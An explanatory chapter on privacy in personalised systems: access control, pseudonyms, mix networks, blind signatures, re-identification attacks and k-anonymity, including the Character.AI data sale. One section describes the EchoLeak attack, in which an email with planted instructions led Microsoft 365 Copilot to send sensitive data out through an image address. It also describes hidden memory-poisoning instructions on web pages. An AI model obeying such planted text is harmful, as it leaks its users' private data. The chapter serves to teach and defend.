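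Roles also reduce the number of decisions. If Mara's model had 12 entries and four applications used it, deciding separately whether each application may read, add or change each entry would take 144 choices. With roles, setting one level for each entry and three roles for each application would take 24.

A single scale of trust is still crude. Mara might give her delivery address a high level, but the bookshop needs it to post her parcels. Giving the bookshop a high consumer role would also let it see her symptom searches. If the operator lowers the address to medium instead, the news reader can see it. A separate set of roles for each kind of data would solve this, but it would bring back some of the complexity that roles were meant to remove.

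The reference monitor is the component that enforces these settings. Anderson set out its requirements in a 1972 study for the US Air Force: every request must pass through it, nobody may tamper with it, and it must be small enough for experts to verify. On Tuesday morning, a request from Mara's news reader would go like this:

1. The news reader asks to read the "local health services" entry for Mara and signs the message with its digital key.
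2. The monitor checks the signature, so that the advertiser can't pose as the news reader.
3. It looks up the news reader's roles and finds a consumer role at the medium level.
4. It looks up the entry and finds that reading requires a consumer role at medium or above.
5. It passes the request to the server, which returns the score of 0.6, and it logs the exchange.

If the advertiser sent the same request, the monitor would stop it at step 4. The wording of the refusal can also reveal what is in the profile. If the advertiser asked for an entry called "multiple sclerosis", the reply "permission denied" would suggest that Mara has one, so a well-designed monitor gives the same reply for forbidden and missing entries.

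### What happens after a permitted read

The monitor can't control how the score is used after it leaves the server. The news reader can sell the advertiser space on pages shown to "readers interested in health", and the advertiser can record that Mara's browser loaded one of those pages. This can happen without any application breaking a rule on the server. Only a contract or the law can then restrict the news reader, and Mara is unlikely to find out if it violates either.

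Inference causes a similar gap, because the monitor protects only existing entries and the advertiser can create a new one from entries it may read. If Mara gave her purchase categories a low level because she thought they were harmless, the advertiser could use the kind of model that Berke and colleagues trained to estimate her age, her race or whether she smokes. It could then store that estimate on its own computers, outside the monitor's control.

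Some designs limit what an application can learn when it is allowed to read a profile. Personis, a user modelling server from the University of Sydney, lets people control which evidence each application may draw on. Kobsa and Schreck further protected people by separating the model from the person's name, using pseudonyms and a network that hides where messages come from.

### Assistants connected to email and other tools

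An AI assistant with access to a person's email, calendar and files holds all three roles at the highest level of trust. It reads information from every setting, and adds to and rewrites its own memory. When Mara connects her mailbox, the mail service issues the assistant's software a token, a digital key. The mail service still acts as a reference monitor and checks the token on each request. But the mailbox holds letters from her clinic, her employer and her brother, and the software can place all of them in the same prompt. The language model has no dependable barrier between the letters when it writes a reply.

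An attack called EchoLeak exploited this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The security firm Aim Security published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for the assistant. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions, Copilot put the most sensitive details into the web address of an image, and the victim's browser sent them out when it tried to load the image. The victim didn't have to click anything. Access checks could not have caught this, because Copilot read only material that the victim was entitled to read.

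Outsiders can also write to an assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, with hidden instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In Kobsa and Schreck's terms, each company had made itself a producer without anyone assigning it the role.

One remedy is to return to separate user models. ChatGPT and Claude both let a user keep the memory of one project apart from the rest, so Mara could discuss her symptoms in one project and write her cover letters outside it. But she has to sort the conversations herself, and people rarely know in advance which ones will turn personal.

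Software could instead store less. In *Personalize-then-Store*, Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that current memory systems apply one policy to everybody, although people differ in what they need an assistant to remember. Someone who develops recipes over many months may ask about travel only in passing, while someone who spends a year planning a honeymoon may look up only the odd recipe. They built a test from 20 invented users, who averaged 54 conversations each over about 17 simulated months, and tried software that identifies passing conversations and stores nothing from them. When the software identified these conversations perfectly, the memory kept considerably more of the useful facts within the same storage limit. Methods that had to work out which conversations were passing gained only a little.

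The filter that In and colleagues tested was meant to save space, and they measured how long useful facts survived, not how many sensitive ones stayed out. It could still serve purpose limitation. If Mara asks about numb fingers only once, a system that recognised the question as a passing one would not store it, and so could not bring it up in her next cover letter.

### Moving a memory from one assistant to another

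People can also move an assistant's memories of them from one company to another. Google's import tool for Gemini works by copy and paste, and Anthropic offers a similar method for Claude. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, which replies with a list of what it has stored. The user then pastes that list into the new assistant, which turns it into its own memories.

No reference monitor controls this transfer, because Mara carries the text herself. She can read the list and delete lines before she pastes it, which is an advantage over an exchange between two servers. But the old assistant writes the list and may leave things out. Mara cannot easily check, because OpenAI does not show users all of ChatGPT's profile, as Caswell found. She also has to approve entries from every part of her life at once. If she pastes the list into an assistant that her employer pays for,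 a remark about her brother's illness moves from a private setting to her workplace.

Copying a profile to a new assistant doesn't delete it from the old one, so two companies now hold the details Mara once told one. The two copies are nearly identical on the day of the transfer and then diverge. If Mara corrects a mistake in Gemini, the mistake remains in ChatGPT.

### When the whole store changes hands

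Users choose whether to import their profiles into another system, but when a company is sold, its owner can transfer millions of profiles at once. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Many of its users are teenagers, and some confided in its characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. The data on sale included chat logs, IP addresses, locations and "risk scores", according to a second Futurism article by Harrison Dupré, from December 2026. Risk scores are the company's own conclusions about users, so the buyer would receive inferences as well as what people typed.

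US bankruptcy law requires a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, when a sale of personal data would break the seller's own privacy policy. Congress added that rule in 2005, after the failed online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list despite a promise never to share it. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid Toysmart $50,000 to destroy the list.

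The rule gives companies a reason to write permissive policies. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued its policy already allowed the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court for an ombudsman anyway, and so did 39 states and the District of Columbia. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The states had also set nine conditions on the handling of user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page contract form the company gave bidders.

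On 14 November Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for its app and user data, at $10 million. The judge let the bid go forward only if the company revealed who was behind it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder".

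Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, for the platform, its AI models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is less than $1.20 per account, even if the platform and the models were worth nothing. At a hearing on 7 and 8 December, a court is due to decide whether the sale goes through (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

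Purpose limitation gives the company a reasonable defence. The buyer plans to keep the service running, so the chats would still serve the purpose for which users wrote them, and users would keep their conversations. Contextual integrity counts against the sale because it would give the chats to a new recipient. Someone who confided in a character accepted that Character.AI would hold the chats, not an investment fund's new subsidiary. Access control offers no protection because whoever owns the server can change the access roles.

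Colin Adams, the company's chief executive, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner is committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. If the court told the company to leave children's chats out of the sale, the company would have to know which users are under 18. A 15-year-old who signed up with a false date of birth would count as an adult unless the company inferred the user's real age, which the user had tried to hide.

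## How can a system personalise for someone whose name it does not know?

A system can personalise for an unnamed person as long as it can recognise her when she returns. Kobsa and Schreck based their 2003 article on the claim that personalisation needs linkability but not identity. If Mara's server followed this principle, a company that bought the server in a bankruptcy sale would get a record of what "reader 302" likes, with no name or address attached.

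The bookshop's rating formula never used Mara's name, so replacing it with a pseudonym doesn't change its predictions. But if the shop treats each of her visits as a new customer's, her three ratings end up in three separate rows. The average of a single rating is that rating, so each one is 0 points from its row's average. The similarity formula then gives 0 ÷ 0, and the shop cannot compare her with anybody.

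Schafer and colleagues (2001) seem to disagree with Kobsa and Schreck, but mostly about what to call anonymous. "Anonymizing techniques are disasters for recommenders," they wrote in *E-Commerce Recommender Applications*, because a site that cannot recognise a customer can hardly collect data about her. They were thinking of customers who hide their network address or reject cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. The objection is correct for those customers, who do remove the link between visits. But the same passage asks for alternatives that keep a "persistent identity", words that Kobsa and Schreck left out when they quoted it. Schafer and colleagues favoured a separate identifier for each site, which is a pseudonym.

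### Five levels of identification

Kobsa and Schreck distinguished five levels:

| Level | What the person does | Mara at the health site |
|---|---|---|
| Super-identification | Proves who they are with a credential from an outside authority | Signs in with a government-issued digital identity card |
| Identification | Names themselves and proves it with a secret | Signs in under her own name with a password |
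| Latent identification | Identifies themselves once, then uses a pseudonym that its issuer can trace | Shows her passport to a registrar and becomes "Heron" |
| Pen-name identification | Uses a pseudonym that nobody else can trace | Signs up as "Heron" and tells nobody |
| Anonymity | Gives no identifier | Reads without signing in and deletes the site's cookies |

The health site can recognise Mara on her next visit at every level except anonymity. If it asks for her name, it collects data that it does not use to make recommendations.

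The health site sees only "Heron" whether Mara uses latent identification or a pen name. With latent identification, a registrar keeps a list that links Heron to Mara. A court can order the registrar to say who Heron is, and a thief can steal the list. With a pen name there is no such list, but if Mara forgets her password, she can't prove that Heron's profile is hers.

### Four properties and three types of anonymity

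Choosing a pseudonym is not enough, because the messages that carry it can give its owner away. Kobsa, in *Current Work on Privacy in Personalized Systems*, lists four properties that a pseudonymous system should have, based partly on an international security standard:

- **Unidentifiable:** neither the health site nor anyone else can work out who Heron is.
- **Linkable for the system:** the health site can connect everything Heron does, across all of Heron's visits.
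- **Unlinkable for third parties:** Mara's internet provider cannot tell that two messages came from the same person.
- **Unobservable for third parties:** the provider cannot tell that she uses the health site at all.

Kobsa allows a weaker version of unidentifiability, in which a registrar can still trace the pseudonym to a person. Unobservability is listed separately because the fact that someone uses a site can reveal something about them. Ordinary web encryption hides which pages Mara reads, but her internet provider can still see that she connected to a site about multiple sclerosis.

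Three types of anonymity must all hold to keep outsiders from identifying Heron. Environmental anonymity comes from the other people using the system. If 500 people in Mara's town visit the health site, any of them could have made a given visit, but if she is the only visitor from the town, every visit from there is hers. Content-based anonymity means that nothing in the messages identifies her, so it fails if Heron types a street address. Procedural anonymity means that the way messages travel doesn't reveal who she is, for example through her network address.

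A weakness in one type of anonymity cancels the protection of the others. Even among 500 users, Mara can be identified if the site logs her home network's address. If she signs a comment with her own name, hiding that address does not help. Designers can build procedural anonymity into a system, but they have much less control over how many people use it or over what users type and do, which can identify them in ways that are easy to miss.

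### How far one pseudonym should reach

Kobsa's four properties treat the personalised system as a single party. Mara has four applications on one server, and if she is Heron to all of them, the advertiser can connect her symptoms with her news reading and her likely change of job. It may not know her name, but it can still choose which adverts she sees. She can limit this by using several pseudonyms:

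| Type | When the pseudonym changes | Mara's choice | What the split costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role pseudonym | With the role she is playing | "Heron" for health matters, "Spoke" for reading and shopping | Health searches no longer bring related news stories or books |
| Relationship pseudonym | With the application | A different name for each of the four | The bookshop also loses her interest in cycling and starts with bestsellers |
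| Transaction pseudonym | With every visit or purchase | A new name each time | No application remembers anything from earlier visits |

A shop can still offer some personalisation when its customers use transaction pseudonyms. Schafer and colleagues describe shops that recommend items based on the page a customer is viewing or the contents of her basket, without using her history. Mara could still see "customers who bought this book also bought", but the shop could not calculate her predicted rating of 4.5 stars.

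Splitting a model can also improve it. Schafer and colleagues give the example of a parent who shops for himself under one identity and for his children under another, so the recommender doesn't have to guess whom he is shopping for. Mara could read about multiple sclerosis under a third role, "carer", and keep her brother's illness out of her own health profile. But she would have to remember to switch every time. If she once ordered a health book as Spoke after finding it as Heron, someone who saw both records might connect them.

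Software can do the switching between sites. Gabber, Gibbons and colleagues (1999) describe the Lucent Personalized Web Assistant, a service that supplied its users with alias identities for websites. When a sign-up form asked for a name, the user typed a short code, and the service replaced it with the alias. A simple way to produce such aliases is to calculate them:

alias = F(secret, site)

F is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. It always produces the same alias from Mara's secret and the bookshop's address, so the bookshop recognises her. The health site's address produces a different alias, and neither site can work out the other's alias or the secret. The service doesn't need to store a list of her aliases.

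The Lucent service also gave users alias e-mail addresses, each made by encrypting the user's ID with a secret key. A forwarding service that held the key could decrypt the address on an incoming message to find out whose it was. The weakness is that anyone with the key could identify the user behind any alias address. As Schafer and colleagues put it, people have to trust the anonymiser not to sell its mappings. Gabber and colleagues noted that aliases could be created in the user's own browser. The e-mail forwarder had to run elsewhere, because the alias address would otherwise lead straight to the user's machine.

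### Sending messages through a mix network

A mix network spreads that trust over several operators. Chaum's 1981 paper *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* proposed it as a way to hide who is writing to whom without a central authority that everyone must trust. A mix is a relay computer that collects messages, removes a layer of encryption from each, and sends them on in a different order.

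Suppose Mara's computer wants to inform the news reader that Spoke opened a hospital story. It picks three mixes, A, B and C, and wraps the message in three layers:

A( to B: B( to C: C( to the news reader: "Spoke opened article 15" )))

Here A( … ) means text encrypted so that only mix A can read it. Mix A decrypts its layer and finds the address of mix B and a block it cannot read. Mix B decrypts that block and finds the address of mix C and another block it cannot read. Mix C decrypts its block, finds the news reader's address and passes on the message.

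Layers alone would not stop someone who watches the cables, because if one message went into mix A and one came out, the watcher would know they were the same. Each mix therefore waits until it holds a batch, perhaps 20 messages of equal length, and sends them out in shuffled order. Removing a layer changes how every message looks, so the watcher cannot match them by their text. At 6 in the morning a batch could take a long time to fill, so the mix can add dummy messages. It also has to discard duplicates, or an attacker could resend a copy of Mara's message and look for the one message that comes out twice.

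Kobsa and Schreck used such a network to hide the user, and also the server that holds the user model. Mara might keep her model on a computer at home, or on one that her employer runs. An application that knew the server's network address could then guess who Spoke was, however carefully Mara had hidden her own messages. But the application still has to be able to ask the server questions, and Chaum's untraceable return addresses make that possible. Mara's server prepares a return path in advance, with a fresh key for each mix:

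C( key 1, to B: B( key 2, to A: A( key 3, to the server )))

The news reader receives this block together with the pseudonym, the address of mix C, and a public key that lets it encrypt questions for the server. Its request for Spoke's interest in "local health services" then goes like this:

1. The news reader signs and encrypts the question, attaches the block, and sends both to mix C.
2. Mix C opens the outer layer of the block and finds key 1 and the address of B. It encrypts the question again with key 1, so that the question looks different, and sends it on with the rest of the block.
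3. Mix B does the same with key 2, and mix A with key 3. Mix A then delivers the question to the server.
4. The server chose all three keys, so it can remove the added encryption and read the question.
5. The reference monitor finds the news reader's public key in a directory of certificates, then checks its signature and role as before.
6. The server wraps the score of 0.6 in layers and sends it back through the mixes.

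The news reader receives its answer without the model's location. But the server can identify the application that sent the request, because role-based access control would be useless if applications were anonymous too.

### How many operators must conspire

Anonymity complexity is the number of parties that would have to combine their knowledge to break someone's anonymity. A single relay that hides Mara's address has a complexity of one, because its operator can expose her alone. For her message through three mixes, each operator sees this much:

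| Operator | Receives the message from | Sends it to |
|---|---|---|
| Mix A | Mara's computer | Mix B |
| Mix B | Mix A | Mix C |
| Mix C | Mix B | The news reader |

The operator of A knows that Mara sent something. The operator of C knows that somebody wrote to the news reader as Spoke. If A and B share their records, they can follow Mara's message only as far as C, which mixes it into a batch of 20. If B and C share theirs, they can trace Spoke's message back to A's batch, but only A knows who sent it. All three operators together can connect Mara with Spoke by combining their records, so the complexity is three. Complexity counts operators rather than machines, so three mixes that belong to one company have a complexity of one.

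This count is right for a single message, but it overstates the protection for someone who writes every day. Suppose B is honest but A and C share their records. On Monday they learn that Spoke is one of the 20 people in a batch. On Tuesday Spoke writes again in another batch of 20. If the other 19 senders are drawn at random from 2,000 users each day, there is about an 83% chance that none of Monday's other 19 senders is in Tuesday's batch. Mara would then be the only person in both batches, and A and C would know after two days that she is Spoke.

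Personalisation makes this worse, because the news reader depends on Spoke coming back every morning under the same name. The remedy is for every user's computer to send a message in every batch, using dummies when there is nothing to report. Comparing batches then reveals nothing, because every user is in all of them, but the network has to carry a lot of dummy traffic. Kobsa and Schreck's approach at least lets a sender vary the route. Mara could send her health searches through more mixes than her cycling news, though they would take longer to arrive.

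### What pseudonymity costs

Most of the problems with pseudonyms arise when a purchase has to be paid for and delivered. The bookshop has to charge Mara and post her a parcel. In 2001 Schafer and colleagues suggested digital cash, single-use card numbers, and delivery firms that would accept a parcel addressed to a one-time pseudonym, and noted that such services did not yet exist. Banks now issue single-use card numbers, and parcel lockers open with a code. But the bank knows whose card it is, and the locker company usually has a phone number, so either can identify her. Without such services, Mara has to rely on the shop's promise to forget the connection between her pseudonym and her address once the parcel has gone.

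Pseudonyms also make abuse easier. If the bookshop bans someone for posting fake reviews, the person can return under a new name a minute later. Free pseudonyms weaken other customers' privacy too, because the attack by Calandrino and colleagues depends on creating a group of fake accounts that copy a target's known books.

Latent identification discourages the misuse of pseudonyms, since a registrar can give each person only one pseudonym and can name an offender. It is hard to decide who may order the registrar to name someone. A registrar that can unmask a fraudster for the police can also unmask a patient for an insurer or a dissident for a government. If the register is divided between two bodies, both must cooperate to identify anyone, but they still have to decide which requests to grant. With a pen name, anonymity can't be revoked even when everyone agrees that it should be.

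For companies, the main loss is commercial. Kobsa points out that pseudonymity prevents cross-channel marketing, such as posting a paper catalogue to someone who shops on the web. The bookshop, which pays for the system, also could not connect Spoke's purchases with what Mara buys in its high-street branch, though Mara may want them kept separate.

Early attempts to sell pseudonymity did badly. Lucent turned its assistant into a business called ProxyMate in 1999, and in May 2000 passed the technology to NaviPath, an internet access company, for a minority stake. Zero-Knowledge Systems, a Canadian firm, ran a paid network called Freedom that routed pseudonymous traffic through several relays, and closed it in 2001. The proposal that Schafer and colleagues favoured, a separate identifier for each site, was part of the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard that let browsers read websites'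 privacy policies. The final version of 2002 left the identifiers out. These failures are weaker evidence of low demand than they seem, because the collapse of internet shares in those years also sank many popular services. In 2007 Kobsa advised designers always to allow pseudonyms, and to use a full anonymising infrastructure if one was readily available.

### What present-day services provide

Parts of that infrastructure are now available to ordinary customers, though no company sells the whole of it. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, introduced in 2021, sends web traffic from the Safari browser through two relays. Apple runs one, which sees the user's network address but not the site, and another company runs the other, which sees the site but not the user's address, so the anonymity complexity is two. The relays forward traffic at once instead of collecting it into batches, which would make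 web pages load too slowly, so someone who could watch both ends might match the traffic by its timing. The relay does not help a site recognise a returning visitor, so sites still use cookies and accounts for that.

Sign in with Apple provides that link. It gives each company a different, lasting number for the same customer and can create a forwarding e-mail address, much as the Lucent service did. The number is a relationship pseudonym. Because Apple can trace all of a customer's numbers, the system is a form of latent identification with Apple as the registrar.

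A phone is often not powerful enough to run a large AI model, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can normally read what people ask it. Private processing systems such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) and Google's Private AI Compute (2025) use attestation to limit this access. A chip in the server measures the software that is running and signs the result. The phone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurement matches approved software, and that software is designed to keep nothing after it has replied. The user still has to trust the makers of the chip and the software.

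The phone must also show that it is entitled to the service without revealing whose phone it is. Apple does this with a blind signature, another of Chaum's inventions, which lets a company sign a token it has not seen. Real versions use numbers with hundreds of digits, but the method is the same with small ones. Suppose the company publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33.

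1. Mara's phone picks a token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7.
2. The company checks that Mara is a customer and signs by raising 7 to its secret power: 7⁷ leaves 28. It sends back the 28.
3. The phone divides by the disguise: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is the company's signature on 5.
4. Later the phone presents 5 and 14 through a relay. The company checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, so the signature must be genuine.

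When the company knew who the customer was, it saw the disguised token 7 and its signature 28. When it provides the service, it sees the original token 5 and its signature 14. A different disguise would have turned another token into the same 7, so the company cannot use its records to connect the two events. It also accepts each token only once, which limits abuse without keeping a list of names.

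These tokens are transaction pseudonyms, so the server cannot recognise Mara tomorrow, as Kobsa and Schreck's framework predicts. Personalisation is still possible because her phone can keep the user model and send the relevant parts with each request. But as Kobsa noted in 2007, keeping models on users' own machines stops collaborative filtering from working unless it is redesigned, because no single machine holds everyone's ratings.

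Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, takes a simpler approach. It passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies under DuckDuckGo's network address, so the model company sees a question from DuckDuckGo, not Mara. DuckDuckGo is the only relay, which gives the system a complexity of one.

The services provide the four properties to different degrees:

| Service | Unidentifiable | Linkable for the system | Unlinkable for third parties | Unobservable for third parties |
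|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCloud Private Relay | Partly: hides the address, but not a name typed into a form | No: leaves this to the site | Partly: trackers lose the address but have other clues | Mostly: the internet provider sees the relay, not the site |
| Sign in with Apple | Partly: the site need not get a name, but Apple has it | Yes | Yes, between companies that receive different numbers | No |
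| Private Cloud Compute | Yes, unless the request names the person | No: the phone must supply the history | Yes | Partly: hides the request, but not that the phone made one |
| Duck.ai | Yes for the model company; DuckDuckGo sees the address | Only within a conversation | Yes for the model company | Partly: the provider sees a connection to Duck.ai |

If Mara read the health site through the relay and signed in with a pseudonym, she would have most of what Kobsa and Schreck wanted, as long as she bought nothing. Her privacy would still depend on how many other people used the relay. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's private processing and found that timing in the relay could expose a user under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because so many people's requests pass through together.

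Personalising without a name is hardest for an assistant with memory, because the useful part of its profile is text. Mara's phone could send a request through two relays, with a blind token, to a server that keeps no data. But if the request includes her stored memories, it might still reveal that she cycles, lives in a small town that has just lost its hospital, works at a desk and has a brother with multiple sclerosis, a description that fits very few people.

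## How easily can a pseudonymous profile be traced to a person?

A detailed profile often fits only one person, so a pseudonym protects that person only until someone compares the profile with other information about them. Language models have made this comparison quick and cheap.

### How a few details single out one person

The European Union has about 450 million inhabitants. Suppose that the profile of "Spoke" shows the region where Mara lives, home to 1 in 1,500 of them, and two interests, old bicycles and the history of canals. One person in 1,000 has each interest. If the three traits are independent, so that having one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the expected number of people with all three is

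450,000,000 × 1/1,500 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.3

The region leaves 300,000 candidates, the first interest leaves 300, and the second leaves an expected 0.3. Mara herself certainly fits, so 0.3 is roughly the expected number of other people who fit. The chance that nobody else fits is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. One more interest of the same rarity would reduce the expected number to 0.0003.

Quasi-identifiers are details that do not identify anyone on their own but may do so in combination. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode singled out 87% of the US population. An average postcode area held fewer than 10,000 people, and people under 80 can have 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so most residents shared their combination with nobody else in their area.

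Real traits are seldom independent, so the correct calculation multiplies the number of remaining candidates by the share of *them* who have the next trait. If 1 in 20 canal enthusiasts also repairs old bicycles, the second interest cuts the 300 candidates to 15, not to the 0.3 you would get by assuming independence. Few Europeans follow the closure of Mara's hospital, but perhaps half of her region does, so someone who already knows her region can use that detail to rule out only half the candidates. Dependence can also make someone easier to identify. Speaking Icelandic hardly narrows the search in Iceland, but in a small Irish town it might leave one household.

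Even a unique pseudonymous profile doesn't include a name, so an investigator needs a second source that links the same details to a person's name. Mara has provided one by reviewing a history of canals and a guide to repairing old bicycles under her own name.

### AOL's searchers and Netflix's subscribers

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, for researchers to study. It had replaced each user's name with a number, which linked three months of that person's searches. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two New York Times reporters identified one user. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, house sales in her neighbourhood, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed they were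 hers. She had also searched for "numb fingers" and a long list of illnesses, but she said she often looked up medical conditions for friends, so someone who identified her from the log could still have drawn the wrong conclusion about her health.

Two months later, Netflix released 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, replacing their names with random numbers. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) calculated how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find their record.

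Their method compares the few ratings and dates the attacker knows with every record in the data. Agreement on an obscure film counts for more, because each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The method reports a match only if the gap between the two best-scoring records is large compared with the spread of all the scores. It can therefore tolerate mistakes in what the attacker knows.

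Narayanan and Shmatikov's method could single out 99% of the Netflix records using eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. To attach names, the researchers compared the data with public reviews by about 50 users of the film site IMDb and found two strong matches, which they could not independently confirm. The two users' Netflix records also contained ratings they had not made public, some of which hinted at political or religious views. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit over privacy.

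### Times of activity

A record can be distinctive even if it contains no interests. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, studied pseudonymous logs from an electronic textbook system that 752 pupils at a Japanese secondary school had used for four months. Knowing four separate minutes in which a pupil was using the system was enough to single out that pupil in 91.3% of cases. Someone might learn those times from social media posts about homework.

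The arithmetic is the same as for Mara's interests. Suppose 1 in 10 of the other pupils was also active in each known minute. Four known minutes then leave 751 × (1/10)⁴ = 0.08 other candidates. If the school replaced each time with a date, perhaps 9 in 10 pupils would be active on each known day, leaving 751 × (9/10)⁴, or about 490 candidates. Both shares are invented, but Ito and colleagues found the same effect in the real logs, where even eight known dates singled out almost nobody. Coarser times protected a university class of 51 less well, as its members opened the material on different days.

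Larger groups offered more protection. The share of learners whom known minutes could single out levelled off below 60% for the language app Duolingo and below 30% for an app for practising an English exam. Ito and colleagues point out that these figures measure uniqueness, which may overstate the risk that somebody will put a name to a record.

### Language models as investigators

The Netflix attack needed tables of ratings, but most people leave ordinary text, which until recently a person had to interpret slowly by hand. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated this with language models in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their system summarises what each account reveals about its owner, finds the accounts with the most similar summaries, compares the best candidates closely and gives its choice a confidence level. If the confidence is too low, it does not name a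 match.

To check the answers, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. One test used people who had linked their LinkedIn page from their profile on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then had the system find each person's forum account. In two other tests, they split individual Reddit accounts in two and had the system match the halves.

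The table gives recall, the share of people whom the system matched correctly, at 99% precision. This means that 99% of the matches it proposed were right. The last column shows a method modelled on the Netflix attack.

| Task | People sought | Candidate accounts | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
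| Reunite a Reddit user's film posts from different forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reunite a Reddit user's earlier and later posts, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The score for film posts was low because nearly half of those users had mentioned only one film in both places. People who had mentioned more films in both places were easier to identify. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for people with ten or more.

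Lermen and colleagues gave a web-searching agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and told it to name them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. Given 33 of these interviews, the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not be certain.

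These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is careful. People who linked their forum account to their LinkedIn page were not hiding, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. In the main tests, every person sought had an account among the candidates. An attacker usually can't know whether this is true, and it makes a large difference to precision.

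Suppose a system finds the right account for 45% of the people who have one, and picks a wrong account for 0.5% of people, whether or not they have one. If it searches for 10,000 people who all have accounts, it makes 4,500 correct matches and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. If only 100 of the 10,000 have accounts, it makes 45 correct matches and about 50 wrong ones, so more than half of its matches are wrong.

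An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only 1 person in 10,000 had an account to find, their system could find about 9% of those people while 90% of its matches were correct. They conclude that anyone who posts under a lasting username should assume that others can link it to their real identity. The evidence supports that advice for people who post often and in detail.

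### Hiding each record in a group

Samarati and Sweeney proposed a defence against this kind of matching in 1998. A dataset has *k*-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. With *k* = 5, someone who knows Mara's age, sex and region finds at least five matching records and has at most a 1 in 5 chance of picking hers. The publisher achieves this by making details vaguer, such as changing an age of 43 to "40 to 49", or by deleting records that still stand out.

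The group hides which record is Mara's, but not what its members have in common. If all five records show searches about multiple sclerosis, the attacker learns that Mara made such searches without knowing which record is hers. Later methods also require variety within each group.

Detailed profiles are much harder to group. Twenty yes-or-no interests can combine in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million, so most of the 300,000 people in Mara's region could easily have a unique combination. The publisher would have to remove most of the interests that make the data useful to put each person in a group of five.

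### Google's search data

This conflict between privacy and usefulness underlies a current dispute over the search data of most Europeans. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest online platforms, requires Google to share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web. Google must first anonymise any personal data.

In March 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, began offering a dataset that included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports from the European Commission's decision that Alphabet's thresholds removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and 30% to 40% of all search traffic. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample. A small search engine needs data on rare searches because its own users already type plenty of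 common ones.

In July 2026 the Commission ordered Alphabet to use a different method. Suppose that Mara types "numb fingers cycling at night" into her phone at 6:12 one morning. The new rules would treat her search like this:

| Step | Effect on Mara's search |
|---|---|
| Remove identifiers | Her account name, network address and the time disappear, but the date stays |
| Delete searches with rare terms | The search stays, because at least 50 signed-in users have recently searched for each of its words; one with her street address should disappear |
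| Delete very long searches | The search stays, because it is not longer than 95% of the different searches made in its language in 2025 |
| Make the location vaguer | The data show her region only if at least 1,000 signed-in users there share her language and type of device; otherwise they show only her country |
| Break up the history | At most three closely related searches stay together, under a random number |

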